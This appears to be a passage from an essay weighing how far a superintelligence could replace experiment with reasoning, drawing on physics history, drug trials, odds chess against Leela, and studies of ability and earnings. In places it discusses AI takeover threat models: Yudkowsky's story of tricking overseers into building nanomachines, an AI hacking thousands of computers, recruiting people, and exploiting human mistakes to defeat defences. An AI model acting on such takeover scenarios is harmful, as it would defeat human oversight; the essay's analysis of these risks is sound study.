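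A small advantage in prediction can also add up if an agent uses it many times. A casino's edge on a single roulette bet is small, but over a million spins its profit is almost certain. One developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in the site's history, so luck probably helped. Another company's system gained a more ordinary 6 per cent over a summer. A superintelligence that could make thousands of small bets might get rich without predicting events far ahead. A small advantage would help it less with something it might be able to attempt only once, such as overthrowing a government.

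## How far reasoning can replace observation and experiment

A pinball machine is hard to predict even for someone who knows exactly the laws that govern it. But scientists usually don't know the laws yet, and have to find them through experiments that can be slow and expensive. If a superintelligence could work out how nature behaves from a small amount of data, it could skip much of that work.

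### The alien message

The best-known argument that reasoning could replace observation and experiment is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, and people realise that this is a binary message. The message lasts a month and a half and contains a sort of picture about four million bits long. Physicists spend the ten years before the next message working out what kind of world could produce such a picture, and by the third message they have a good theory of that world's physics.

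The story is an analogy in which humanity represents an AI and the senders represent us. The senders turn out to be not very intelligent, and their computer is probably running humanity as a simulation. People study the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' internet, and trick someone into mixing vials whose contents grow into tiny machines. The takeover lasts three of the senders' days, or half a billion human years.

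Yudkowsky argues that Einstein came nowhere near the limit of what a mind can infer from its senses. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. It might even guess general relativity from one frame if that frame also showed a bent blade of grass.

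Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be inferred from data. On average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But at that limit, twenty bits could pick one possibility out of a million. A frame from a cheap webcam holds about seven million bits, while the laws of physics fit on a sheet of paper. He complains that people assume any limit must be close to human ability, although the power of a supernova is limited too. He doubts that even a superintelligence would get near the limit on inference.

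### What the frames show

titotal, the physicist who examined Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, replied in 2023 by going through what the frames would contain. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre shift further than those near its edge, which could reveal that the world has three dimensions. A third frame could reveal that the apple is speeding up. After that the returns fall quickly, because frame 2,001 mostly repeats what the first 2,000 showed.

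A video of two apples falling side by side doesn't show that masses attract each other, because the attraction is too weak. Two apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. (titotal's figure for the resulting movement is about ten times too slow, but the correct figure is still far too small for a camera to detect.) Both apples appear to fall straight down, which looks like evidence against Newton's law of gravitation. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s, he needed balls of about 160 kg, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

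The video also has simpler explanations, such as that the camera is in an accelerating rocket or that objects naturally speed up downwards. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about ten trillion trillion times heavier than anything in the picture. As an illustration, titotal shows readers one image of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without using Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity.

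Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. titotal takes the story to mean that the superintelligence would think these theories likely, but Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be considering general relativity. That weaker claim may well be true. An ideal reasoner needn't find a planet outside the frame far-fetched either, since few simple laws would produce a world that stops at the edge of a picture. But a theory on a long list of candidates is of little use for building anything until somebody finds out whether it is right.

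### Why more thought can't break a tie

Bayes' rule shows how data should change the odds between two theories, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The left side gives the odds after seeing the data $D$, and the first fraction on the right gives the odds before. The last fraction compares how probable the data are under each theory. Let $A$ be the theory that a planet is pulling the apple down and $B$ the theory that the camera is in a rocket. Both predict the same video, so the last fraction is 1, and someone who starts with odds of three to one in favour of the planet will still have those odds after a million frames.

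A better reasoner might think of a theory that nobody else had, or notice that two theories make different predictions where everyone assumed they made the same ones. But if both theories predict the same thing about the data in hand, no amount of thought will help decide between them. By the *data-processing inequality*, no calculation on a set of data can increase the information it carries about its source.

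Settling the question requires a different kind of data. Gravity weakens with distance from a planet, so a pendulum clock a kilometre above the ground loses about 14 seconds a day. A clock raised by the same distance in an accelerating rocket would lose practically nothing. One clock accurate to a second a day would therefore be enough to distinguish the two cases, which a million frames of video couldn't do.

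Telling Einstein's gravity from Newton's by watching an apple fall is harder still. In a video with 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 11 mm further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. General relativity changes that distance by roughly a billionth, or a tenth of the width of an atom. Even a perfect camera wouldn't help, because Newton's theory with a very slightly heavier Earth predicts the same distance.

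Astronomers had known for years that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit when, in 1846, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Observers in Berlin found Neptune there on the first night they looked. He later used the same reasoning to explain a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit and proposed another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. General relativity eventually explained the anomaly and gave its size, 43 arcseconds a century, with nothing adjusted to fit. Le Verrier was equally clever both times, and it took telescope observations to show which of his predictions was right.

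Physicists trying to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics in a theory of quantum gravity have several elaborate candidates, including string theory, but no experiment to decide between them (Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026)). In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published another, an 83-page proposal written with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes, and reactions were mixed (IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026)). Even if all its calculations are correct, they would not rule out the older theories.

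### The abstraction barrier

The argument so far applies to any reasoner. Genewein and colleagues discuss a narrower worry about today's AI, which learns mostly from human writing. Their co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed the *abstraction barrier*, the hypothesis that such systems can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw observations. They ask readers to imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, all of it written before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

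The thought experiment mixes two difficulties. A model might be unable to invent the idea of a force, which would be a fault in the model that better methods might fix. Or it might invent the idea but have no way to check it, because the old books don't contain the measurements. Genewein and colleagues call the need to check new concepts against physical reality the *embodied bottleneck*. This bottleneck might slow AI progress that depends on new concepts to the pace of experimental science. They add that many copies working together might still become superintelligent even if no single copy got past the bottleneck.

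People who knew only pre-Newtonian science couldn't have reasoned their way to general relativity. Physicists reached it more than two centuries after Newton, and they had new instruments by then.

Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument about Einstein in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He separates deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, and induction, which generalises from many cases, from *abduction*, which invents an explanation for something puzzling. He thinks a language model could have derived general relativity from Einstein's premises but couldn't have come up with the premises. AI systems learn by reducing their prediction errors, and Newton's theory made almost none. A system trained that way would have explained the error in Mercury's predicted orbit by adding a planet, as astronomers did (The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions,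 but world models might*).

Zahavy is right that Einstein had few anomalies to work with, but he did have good data. By 1889 Loránd Eötvös had shown with a balance that different materials fall at the same rate to within about one part in 20 million. Without that fact, Einstein's idea that a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration would have been a guess. Einstein is the best example of how far reasoning can go, but he relied on centuries of careful measurement.

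### Models that have read only old books

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it can, he said, "it's AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human (The News International's *New AGI benchmark*).

Several groups have since trained language models on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on writing from before 1900, then described to it experiments such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, and tended to imitate the language of old physics books without following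 the physics, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

A larger model, talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether it could learn to program in the modern language Python from a few examples. It solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For example, to decode a cipher that shifts each letter forward by five, it changed a plus sign to a minus. The success rate is rising slowly as the models get bigger.

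These failures are weak evidence for an abstraction barrier, because the models also do badly on much easier tasks. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It answered 43 per cent of a set of easy school-science questions correctly, while a modern model about half its size got 77 per cent. Part of that gap comes from questions that would make no sense to someone in 1913, and part from bad scans. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only about 30 per cent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones.

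A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can leak into the training data. A scanned book may have a modern introduction or the wrong date in the catalogue, and talkie could name the US president of 1936. Einstein published the link between gravity and acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model trained on everything up to Hassabis's 1911 cut-off would therefore also have been given much of the jump that Zahavy thinks machines can't make.

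A cleaner test uses laws that the experimenters choose themselves. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model's answers implied a different wrong force law for each system. Newton showed that planetary orbits contain enough information to find the right law, so the failure came from the model rather than the data. Mullainathan is less pessimistic about mathematics, where he thinks an AI's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős introduced some small new abstractions.

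### Plutonium and wind tunnels

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of how small a part thinking plays in a great technical effort. In 2013 the historian Alex Wellerstein broke down its cost of about $1.9 billion. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4 per cent. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium accounted for just over 80 per cent, so most of the cost would have remained even with a perfect bomb design on the first day.

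But the shares don't show how much a better reasoner could have saved. Oak Ridge cost so much partly because nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work, so the project built plants for several at once. It gave up on the gas centrifuge, which later turned out to need a small fraction of the electricity that the other methods used. A designer who knew how to build a good centrifuge in 1942 could have cut the 80 per cent considerably, though the project would still have needed a factory.

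Reasoning replaced the final test for only one of the two atomic bombs. The physicists used the uranium bomb without setting one off first, partly because they trusted their calculations and laboratory measurements and partly because they had enough uranium for only one. They had planned a similar design for plutonium, but in 1944 measurements showed that plutonium from a reactor gave off so many stray neutrons that the bomb would have fizzled. They switched to a much harder design and tested it in New Mexico in July 1945.

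The Wright brothers showed how much time and money well-chosen experiments can save. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. In late 1901 they built a wooden wind tunnel about two metres long and tested up to 200 small model wings in a couple of months. They found that a number engineers had relied on since the 18th century was badly wrong, and they designed their 1902 glider from their own measurements. By their first powered flight on 17 December 1903, they had spent about $1,000 in total.

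Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department and a far more powerful engine than the Wrights'. His unmanned models had flown well, so he built a much bigger version and launched it from a houseboat with a pilot who had never practised in a glider. It fell into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Langley was an experienced experimenter, so he didn't fail for relying on reasoning alone. The Wrights used cheap tests to answer one question at a time, while Langley learned little from his crashes about what to fix.

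### How quickly the world answers

How much a superintelligence would gain from thinking faster depends on how long it has to wait for results and how clear they are.

| Field | A typical test | Wait | Clarity of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer checks a formal proof | Seconds to hours | Right or wrong |
| Software | A programmer runs the tests | Seconds to hours | Clear for whatever the tests cover |
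| Atomic physics | A laser fires pulses at an atom | Hours | Clear after many repeats |
| Chemistry and materials | A chemist makes a compound and measures it | Days to months | Fairly clear, but samples vary |
| Aircraft and rockets | Engineers build and fly a prototype | Months to years | Failure is obvious, the cause often isn't |
| Medicine | Doctors compare patients on a drug with others on a dummy pill | Years | Noisy, so trials need thousands of patients |
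| Economic policy | A government changes a law | Years | Rarely a fair comparison |

AI's most spectacular successes, including proofs of famous conjectures, have come in fields that need little or no experiment, so they are weak evidence of what it can do in fields that depend on slow natural processes. Between these extremes, automation is making experiments faster. At Yale, Anthropic's model Claude controls the laser pulses in an experiment on rubidium atoms and does in a night what would take a person about a week (The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*). Robots can also mix chemicals all night, but they can't make a patient's disease progress faster.

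Suppose a drug cuts the risk of dying within two years from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 6,400 patients to show this reliably, because chance alone often produces a difference that large in a smaller trial. A better designer could recruit patients at higher risk. If the drug cuts their risk from 20 to 16 per cent, about 2,900 patients are enough, but the trial still takes two years.

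An early sign can sometimes stand in for the final outcome. Regulators have approved HIV drugs on 24 weeks of trial data because the amount of virus in the blood is a good guide to how patients will do. But it takes long trials to learn which signs are trustworthy. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats were a warning of sudden death. The reasoning was sensible and the drugs did suppress the beats, but a 1989 trial found that patients on two of them died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

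### How many experiments a better reasoner would need

The strongest counterargument is that a superintelligence would also run experiments but would need far fewer of them. Genewein and colleagues list needing fewer experiments and forming better hypotheses among the factors that could offset the rising difficulty of research.

Suppose a thousand explanations of a disease are equally likely and one is right. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If researchers design each experiment so that half of the remaining explanations predict one result and half predict another, ten are enough, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If a careful reading of existing data has already ruled out all but eight explanations, three experiments are enough. Better reasoning can therefore cut the number of experiments from about 500 to three, but it can eliminate the need for experiments only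 if the existing data already settle the question.

Suppose it takes three yes-or-no experiments to tell eight explanations apart, and each experiment takes five years. Running them one after another takes fifteen years. With enough laboratories, a clever designer could number the explanations in binary, run all three experiments at once, one for each digit, and finish in five years. Finishing any sooner would require a quicker experiment that answers the same question.

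In nature, results are noisy, the right explanation may not be on the list of candidates, and many experiments can't split the possibilities in half. So nobody can calculate how many fewer experiments a superintelligence would need in biology, but people could measure how the number changes as AI improves. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) proposes testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. There, experimenters can often work out the smallest number of experiments that could reveal the law, and see how close each generation of AI gets to it.

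Real laboratories could run a similar comparison by randomly assigning matched problems to teams where people choose the next experiment and teams where an AI does. Existing evidence is mixed. In *EurekaBench* (2026), which lets AI agents run long series of experiments, the agents were better than human scientists at predicting results but much worse at explaining what the results meant. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that models good at solving scientific problems are often much weaker at forecasting what scientists will find next, the skill that would let a system skip an experiment.

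About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, mostly because they turn out to be ineffective or unsafe. Researchers had reasons to expect each of them to succeed. If AI systems chose the candidates and the failure rate fell to five in ten, the number of drugs tested for each success would drop from ten to two.

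## Chess between unequal players

Nobody has measured how many experiments, soldiers or dollars greater intelligence can replace, but chess players have long traded skill against resources in a measurable way. A much stronger player can give *odds*, which means starting without some pieces to make the game more even. At knight odds, for example, the stronger player begins without a knight. The rules and the aim stay the same, and players can repeat the contest thousands of times, which is impossible with a war.

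### The Elo formula

The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score in a game between them is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score depends only on the gap between the ratings. Two players with the same rating expect half a point each per game. If A is rated 1,000 points lower, $10^{1000/400}$ is about 316, so A expects $1/317$, or about 0.3 per cent, of the available points, which is equivalent to one win or two draws in 317 games.

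On the rating scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a typical international master is rated about 2400, a grandmaster must reach 2500, and the best programs are above 3500. The formula that predicts results from ratings is least reliable for very large gaps, because the weaker player's rare wins then depend on accidents such as a software bug.

The formula also gives the value of an extra piece in rating points. If an extra knight lets a player score evenly against someone rated 600 points higher, the knight is worth 600 points to that player.

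### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* reports a 2023 home experiment in which the physicist titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, on its strongest setting on the chess site Lichess. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives titotal about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's wins | Rating that would do as well with equal pieces |
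|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | About 50 | About 2 per cent | About 2870 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50 per cent | About 3550 |
| Queen | 10 | 90 per cent | About 3930 |

At queen odds, where Stockfish starts without its queen, titotal avoided obvious blunders and swapped pieces at every opportunity. By the usual values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), titotal started with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Swapping off all the knights and bishops would make it 27 against 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and leave Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

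Beating Stockfish was much harder with rook odds than with two-bishop odds, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. The extra rook sits in the corner for most of the game, so Stockfish could attack as if the sides were equal and win material before the rook came into play. The numbers are rough, since a player who scores 50 per cent over four games could have a true winning rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent.

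titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details don't matter because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied, "All I need is an extra queen", and concluded that some imbalance of resources will defeat any level of intelligence. At the extreme this is certainly true. With a king and queen against a lone king, a player who knows the technique can force checkmate within ten moves, however clever the defender. titotal did not claim to know what would count as an extra queen in a real conflict.

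The value of an advantage also depends on who holds it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because children often lose pieces by accident. How much humanity's numbers and weapons would help against a superintelligence would likewise depend on how well people used them.

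### Programs trained to play a piece down

Stockfish was designed to win games that start level. Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, has versions built to play from a piece down. Kaufman runs most of them on home computers and lets anyone play against them on Lichess.

In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the earliest version, ordinary Leela with a setting that made it treat its opponent as weaker. The team then trained a separate network for odds games. That December the new network beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). By the Elo formula, the change in results corresponds to a gain of about 280 points, though this estimate is based on only 24 games.

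| Date | Opponent | Leela starts without | Time for each human player | Score (Leela–human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly a few minutes | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly a few minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | A few minutes | 14–2 |
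| Summer 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, against a missing knight | 3 minutes | 14–20 |

(Players also got between one and thirty extra seconds for each move.)

Nakamura was ranked second in the world when he lost 14–2 to Leela, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). The Elo formula predicts that score against an opponent rated about 340 points higher. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he then tried rook odds, expecting the larger handicap to make more of a difference, and was surprised to lose again.

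Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a stricter test than online games against a famous streamer. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club and played slow games for prize money, most of them on real boards. Leela played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. It scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent, which the rating formula converts into a lead of 155 points. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela's *performance rating* was 2321, a little above the standard for a FIDE master, the title below international master. Leela ran on two home computers, played up to 12 games at once on one of them, and moved much faster than the humans did. Its performance rating may be too low, because many of the players were teenagers whose official ratings probably lagged behind their real strength.

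Challenges in 2026 used bigger handicaps and offered a $300 prize. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes one in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. To win, a titled player had to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive fast games. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the humans an extra second for each move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, came out ahead. On 21 March, Kaufman opened a similar challenge in which Leela started without its two knights, and he expected that winning would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

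### How informed people misjudged the handicap

Ten years earlier, the best program and a typical grandmaster were about even in fast games at knight odds. Kaufman wrote in March 2025 that some people back then may have imagined programs giving rook odds one day, but that a suggestion of queen odds "would have been taken as a joke". By the end of 2025, Kaufman estimated that a human needed to be nearly an international master to break even with Leela at queen odds in fast games. *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, a 2025 forum post, reports that the team first expected the program to be competitive at knight odds with players rated about 2400 on Lichess. The program now beats such players overwhelmingly when it starts without either knight.

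titotal's result did not last long either. By early 2024, before anyone had trained a network for queen odds, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the program's strength without a queen at about 1800 in games of moderate length. titotal's Lichess rating in such games was 1600, which gives an expected score of 24 per cent. Against Stockfish, with the same handicap, titotal had won 90 per cent.

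These grandmasters and programmers all underestimated how large a material advantage skill could overcome, even though people have studied chess for centuries. Estimates of how large a lead would protect people against a superintelligence deserve much less trust, because nobody has ever been in such a contest. The same is true of confident claims that no lead would be enough.

### Playing for mistakes

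A player who starts without a queen will lose to perfect play whatever move they make, so a program that looks for the objectively best move has almost no basis for choosing one over another. The chess engine Leela became better at such games by looking for moves that people answer badly.

Suppose a quiet move gives the weaker side a 10 per cent chance of winning, while a trap gives it a 60 per cent chance if the opponent overlooks the one good reply and no chance otherwise. A program that assumes perfect play rejects the trap. But if people overlook the good reply 30 per cent of the time, the trap wins 18 per cent of the time and is the better choice.

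Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much this matters at queen odds, using a fixed opponent.

| Positions examined per move | Wins when the search assumes good replies | Wins when the search assumes fallible replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 800 | 35 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 20,000 | 25 per cent | 82 per cent |

With the ordinary search method, searching longer eventually made the program weaker, because it found the answer to each of its own traps and assumed that its opponent would find it too. In Joshi's method, the program searches the opponent's replies only briefly and records how much of that search went to each one. It then assumes that the opponent chooses replies in those proportions, including mistakes, and continues to search its own moves in depth. This added about 150 rating points against humans online.

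Training also teaches a network to exploit the mistakes people tend to make. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman and a developer explain that the network plays between 100,000 and 500,000 games without a piece against other networks that imitate human players. This teaches it about people in general, but *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, suggests that a program could do even better by studying its opponent's past games.

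Some of what makes odds programs stronger would help against any opponent. Kaufman points out that a player who is behind should avoid even trades whoever the opponent is, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. Kaufman's tests show that the odds programs are much better than normal ones against networks that imitate people, and probably better by a smaller margin against traditional programs.

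This weakens common reassurances about superintelligence that describe how a competent defence would stop a particular plan, because the plan only has to work against the defence people actually put up. In Jerusalem, every human who won with an extra rook scored at least 97 per cent on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some players who scored above 90 per cent still lost.

### Where the extra piece still wins

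Kaufman estimates that in slow games an international master rated about 2400 would break even with Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds. The world's best players should therefore still beat Leela in slow games with an extra knight. Ajedrecista (2025) quotes Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, as saying that members of the Leela team think it will one day beat even the best players at rook odds.

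Larger handicaps let much weaker players win. Playing without its two knights in Jerusalem, Leela won one game, drew three and lost one, a performance rating of only 1743. Without its knights and bishops, it lost to a reader of the Lichess analysis who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess. The reader needed about ten attempts, and the plan was to keep pieces defended and trade them off.

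Time matters almost as much as material. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster rated 2473, played Leela at knight odds with an hour for each game and won the match by 4.5 to 3.5. He won the first two games by steering for blocked positions, which have long troubled chess programs, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. The day after the match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, played nearly the same program with three minutes a game and lost by 8.5 to 0.5, as Kaufman reported in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). At rook odds, Leela's performance rating is 2909 in three-minute games against top grandmasters and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. According to the Leela team, extra time helps the player who is ahead in material more than the one trying to complicate the position.

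Whittington (2026) objects in *Queen for Knight challenge* that very fast games prove nothing, because even strong players make silly errors in them. Kaufman replied that fast games still measure skill, since a strong grandmaster with three minutes plays about as well as a 2200-rated player with half an hour. He added that the program's rating drops by several hundred points at long time limits. The public statistics probably overstate Leela's strength too. According to the Lichess analysis, people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and many people copy the program's speed and play worse than usual.

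In a real conflict, no rule would guarantee people 90 minutes to think. An AI that could break into thousands of computers overnight would leave people little time to respond, much as in a three-minute game. If its plan depended on building factories, people would have months to notice and respond.

### From chess to conflict

Under Vingean uncertainty you can still predict that the smarter player will win, but the odds games show that the outcome also depends on how large a resource advantage the weaker player has. Chess leaves out several things that would affect a conflict between people and a superintelligence, some of which would favour people and some the superintelligence.

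Both chess players can see the whole board. titotal lists secret information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal among the features of the real world that help the more intelligent side. titotal also notes that human generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. A reader of the essay added that people would have the equivalent of an "extra queen" only if they noticed a hostile AI while it was still weak, and that detecting deceit is itself a battle of wits. But hidden information also adds luck. For example, a beginner beats a professional far more often in a single hand of poker than in a single game of chess.

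Chess players also know all the rules before they start, so Leela never had to run experiments to learn how the pieces move. In a war, one side may invent a weapon that the other has never imagined, which favours the better inventor. But the inventor also has to find out whether the weapon works, which may take slow experiments.

Leela could practice almost without limit, and its results depended heavily on that practice. In early 2024 it already played ordinary chess far better than any human, but it lost to Navara at knight odds until its developers had trained it for that handicap against imitations of human players. They could build those imitations because millions of human chess games have been recorded. No comparable record exists of governments resisting an AI, so a superintelligence would have to rely on general ability and whatever it could simulate. It could get much more realistic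 practice at breaking into computers or writing persuasive messages, so the chess results are a better guide to those tasks. Leela could also lose five games in Jerusalem and play again, whereas an AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get another attempt.

Finally, chess pieces never change sides and each player plays alone, but an AI could pay or persuade people to work for it, and people could use other AI systems against it. Consulting a program was the one kind of help that the Jerusalem organisers had to keep out, since a player with an extra rook and a strong program would almost certainly win. titotal suggests that an AI that people can control, backed by most of the world's resources, might defeat a much more intelligent one that they can't.

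## Comparisons with humans, apes and historical conquests

Chess leaves out alliances, inventions and most of what people do together. Evidence from outside games usually comes from comparing clever people with average ones, humans with apes, or small bands of conquerors with the empires they overthrew. In each case the more successful side also had advantages other than individual intelligence, and most of the argument is about which advantage explains its success.

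### Clever people and rich people

One way to test whether intelligence brings power is to compare people's cognitive ability with their wages. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) does this for about 59,000 Swedish men, using their scores on the army's cognitive test at 18 or 19 and their wages over eleven years around the age of 40. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of roughly 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned slightly less.

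Ability may still help above 115. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the model behind the study, in which lucky people of moderate ability fill the top ranks because there are so many of them. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 are brilliant, and a brilliant person has a 10 per cent chance of getting rich while anyone else has a 1 per cent chance. About 10 brilliant people and 99 others get rich, so roughly nine in ten of the rich aren't brilliant, even though brilliance makes someone ten times as likely to get rich.

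The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with 336,000 Finnish conscripts and found that average ability rose faster towards the top of the earnings distribution. Men in the top 1 per cent of earners scored at the 80th percentile on average, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö and two colleagues also compared Finland with Norway, using more than 350,000 men from each, and found almost the same pattern in both countries, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Nobody has explained why Sweden differs, but Terviö suggests that rich Swedes may take more of their income in forms that wage data miss, or that future top earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test.

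The size of the gap is much less disputed. In all three countries the top earners average roughly one standard deviation above the middle, so they are clever as a group, but few are extraordinary.

### Achievement among the gifted

Studies of very able children better show what extra ability adds, because they measure ability first and then track what the children go on to achieve. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) review half a century of these studies in *Intellectual Precocity*. In one, more than 2,300 American children in the top 1 per cent for ability took the SAT, a university entrance exam, by the age of 13. The researchers split them into quarters by score and followed up over 25 years later. In the top quarter, 13.2 per cent held a patent, compared with 4.8 per cent in the bottom quarter and about 1 per cent of the general population. People in the top quarter were also more likely than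 those in the bottom quarter to have incomes in the top 5 per cent nationally (10.5 per cent compared with 4.8 per cent).

Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, found that among people whose highest degree was at the same level, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This suggests that these differences don't arise only because good universities favour the highest scorers.

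A reader of *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* by Stewart-Williams passes on another objection, from the writer Erik Hoel. In a related study of exceptionally gifted children, 95 per cent had skipped grades or had some other form of accelerated schooling, so the study did not show the effects of talent alone. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between the gifted and everyone else. It is a weaker objection to comparisons among the gifted, since nearly all of them had help, though the highest scorers may have had the most.

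The idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold, often an IQ of 120, comes largely from *range restriction*. When a sample covers only a narrow band of some trait, the trait's correlation with anything else shrinks, even if each extra point has the same effect as before. Suppose ability is linearly related to achievement, with a correlation of 0.5 across the whole population. Among the top 1 per cent in ability, people differ much less in ability but just as much in luck, health and ambition, so the correlation drops to about 0.18. A researcher who studied only professors might therefore conclude that ability hardly affects their achievement.

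An easy test hides differences among very able people, because they all get nearly full marks. To avoid this, researchers gave 13-year-olds an exam meant for 17-year-olds. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010) reports that the top 1 per cent in mathematics began at 390 points out of a possible 800, which left plenty of room to tell them apart.

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good* pooled four long-running studies of 48,558 people in Britain and the United States and found no level at which higher cognitive ability scores stopped being useful. However, ability accounted for only between 0.2 and about 26 per cent of the differences between people, depending on the outcome.

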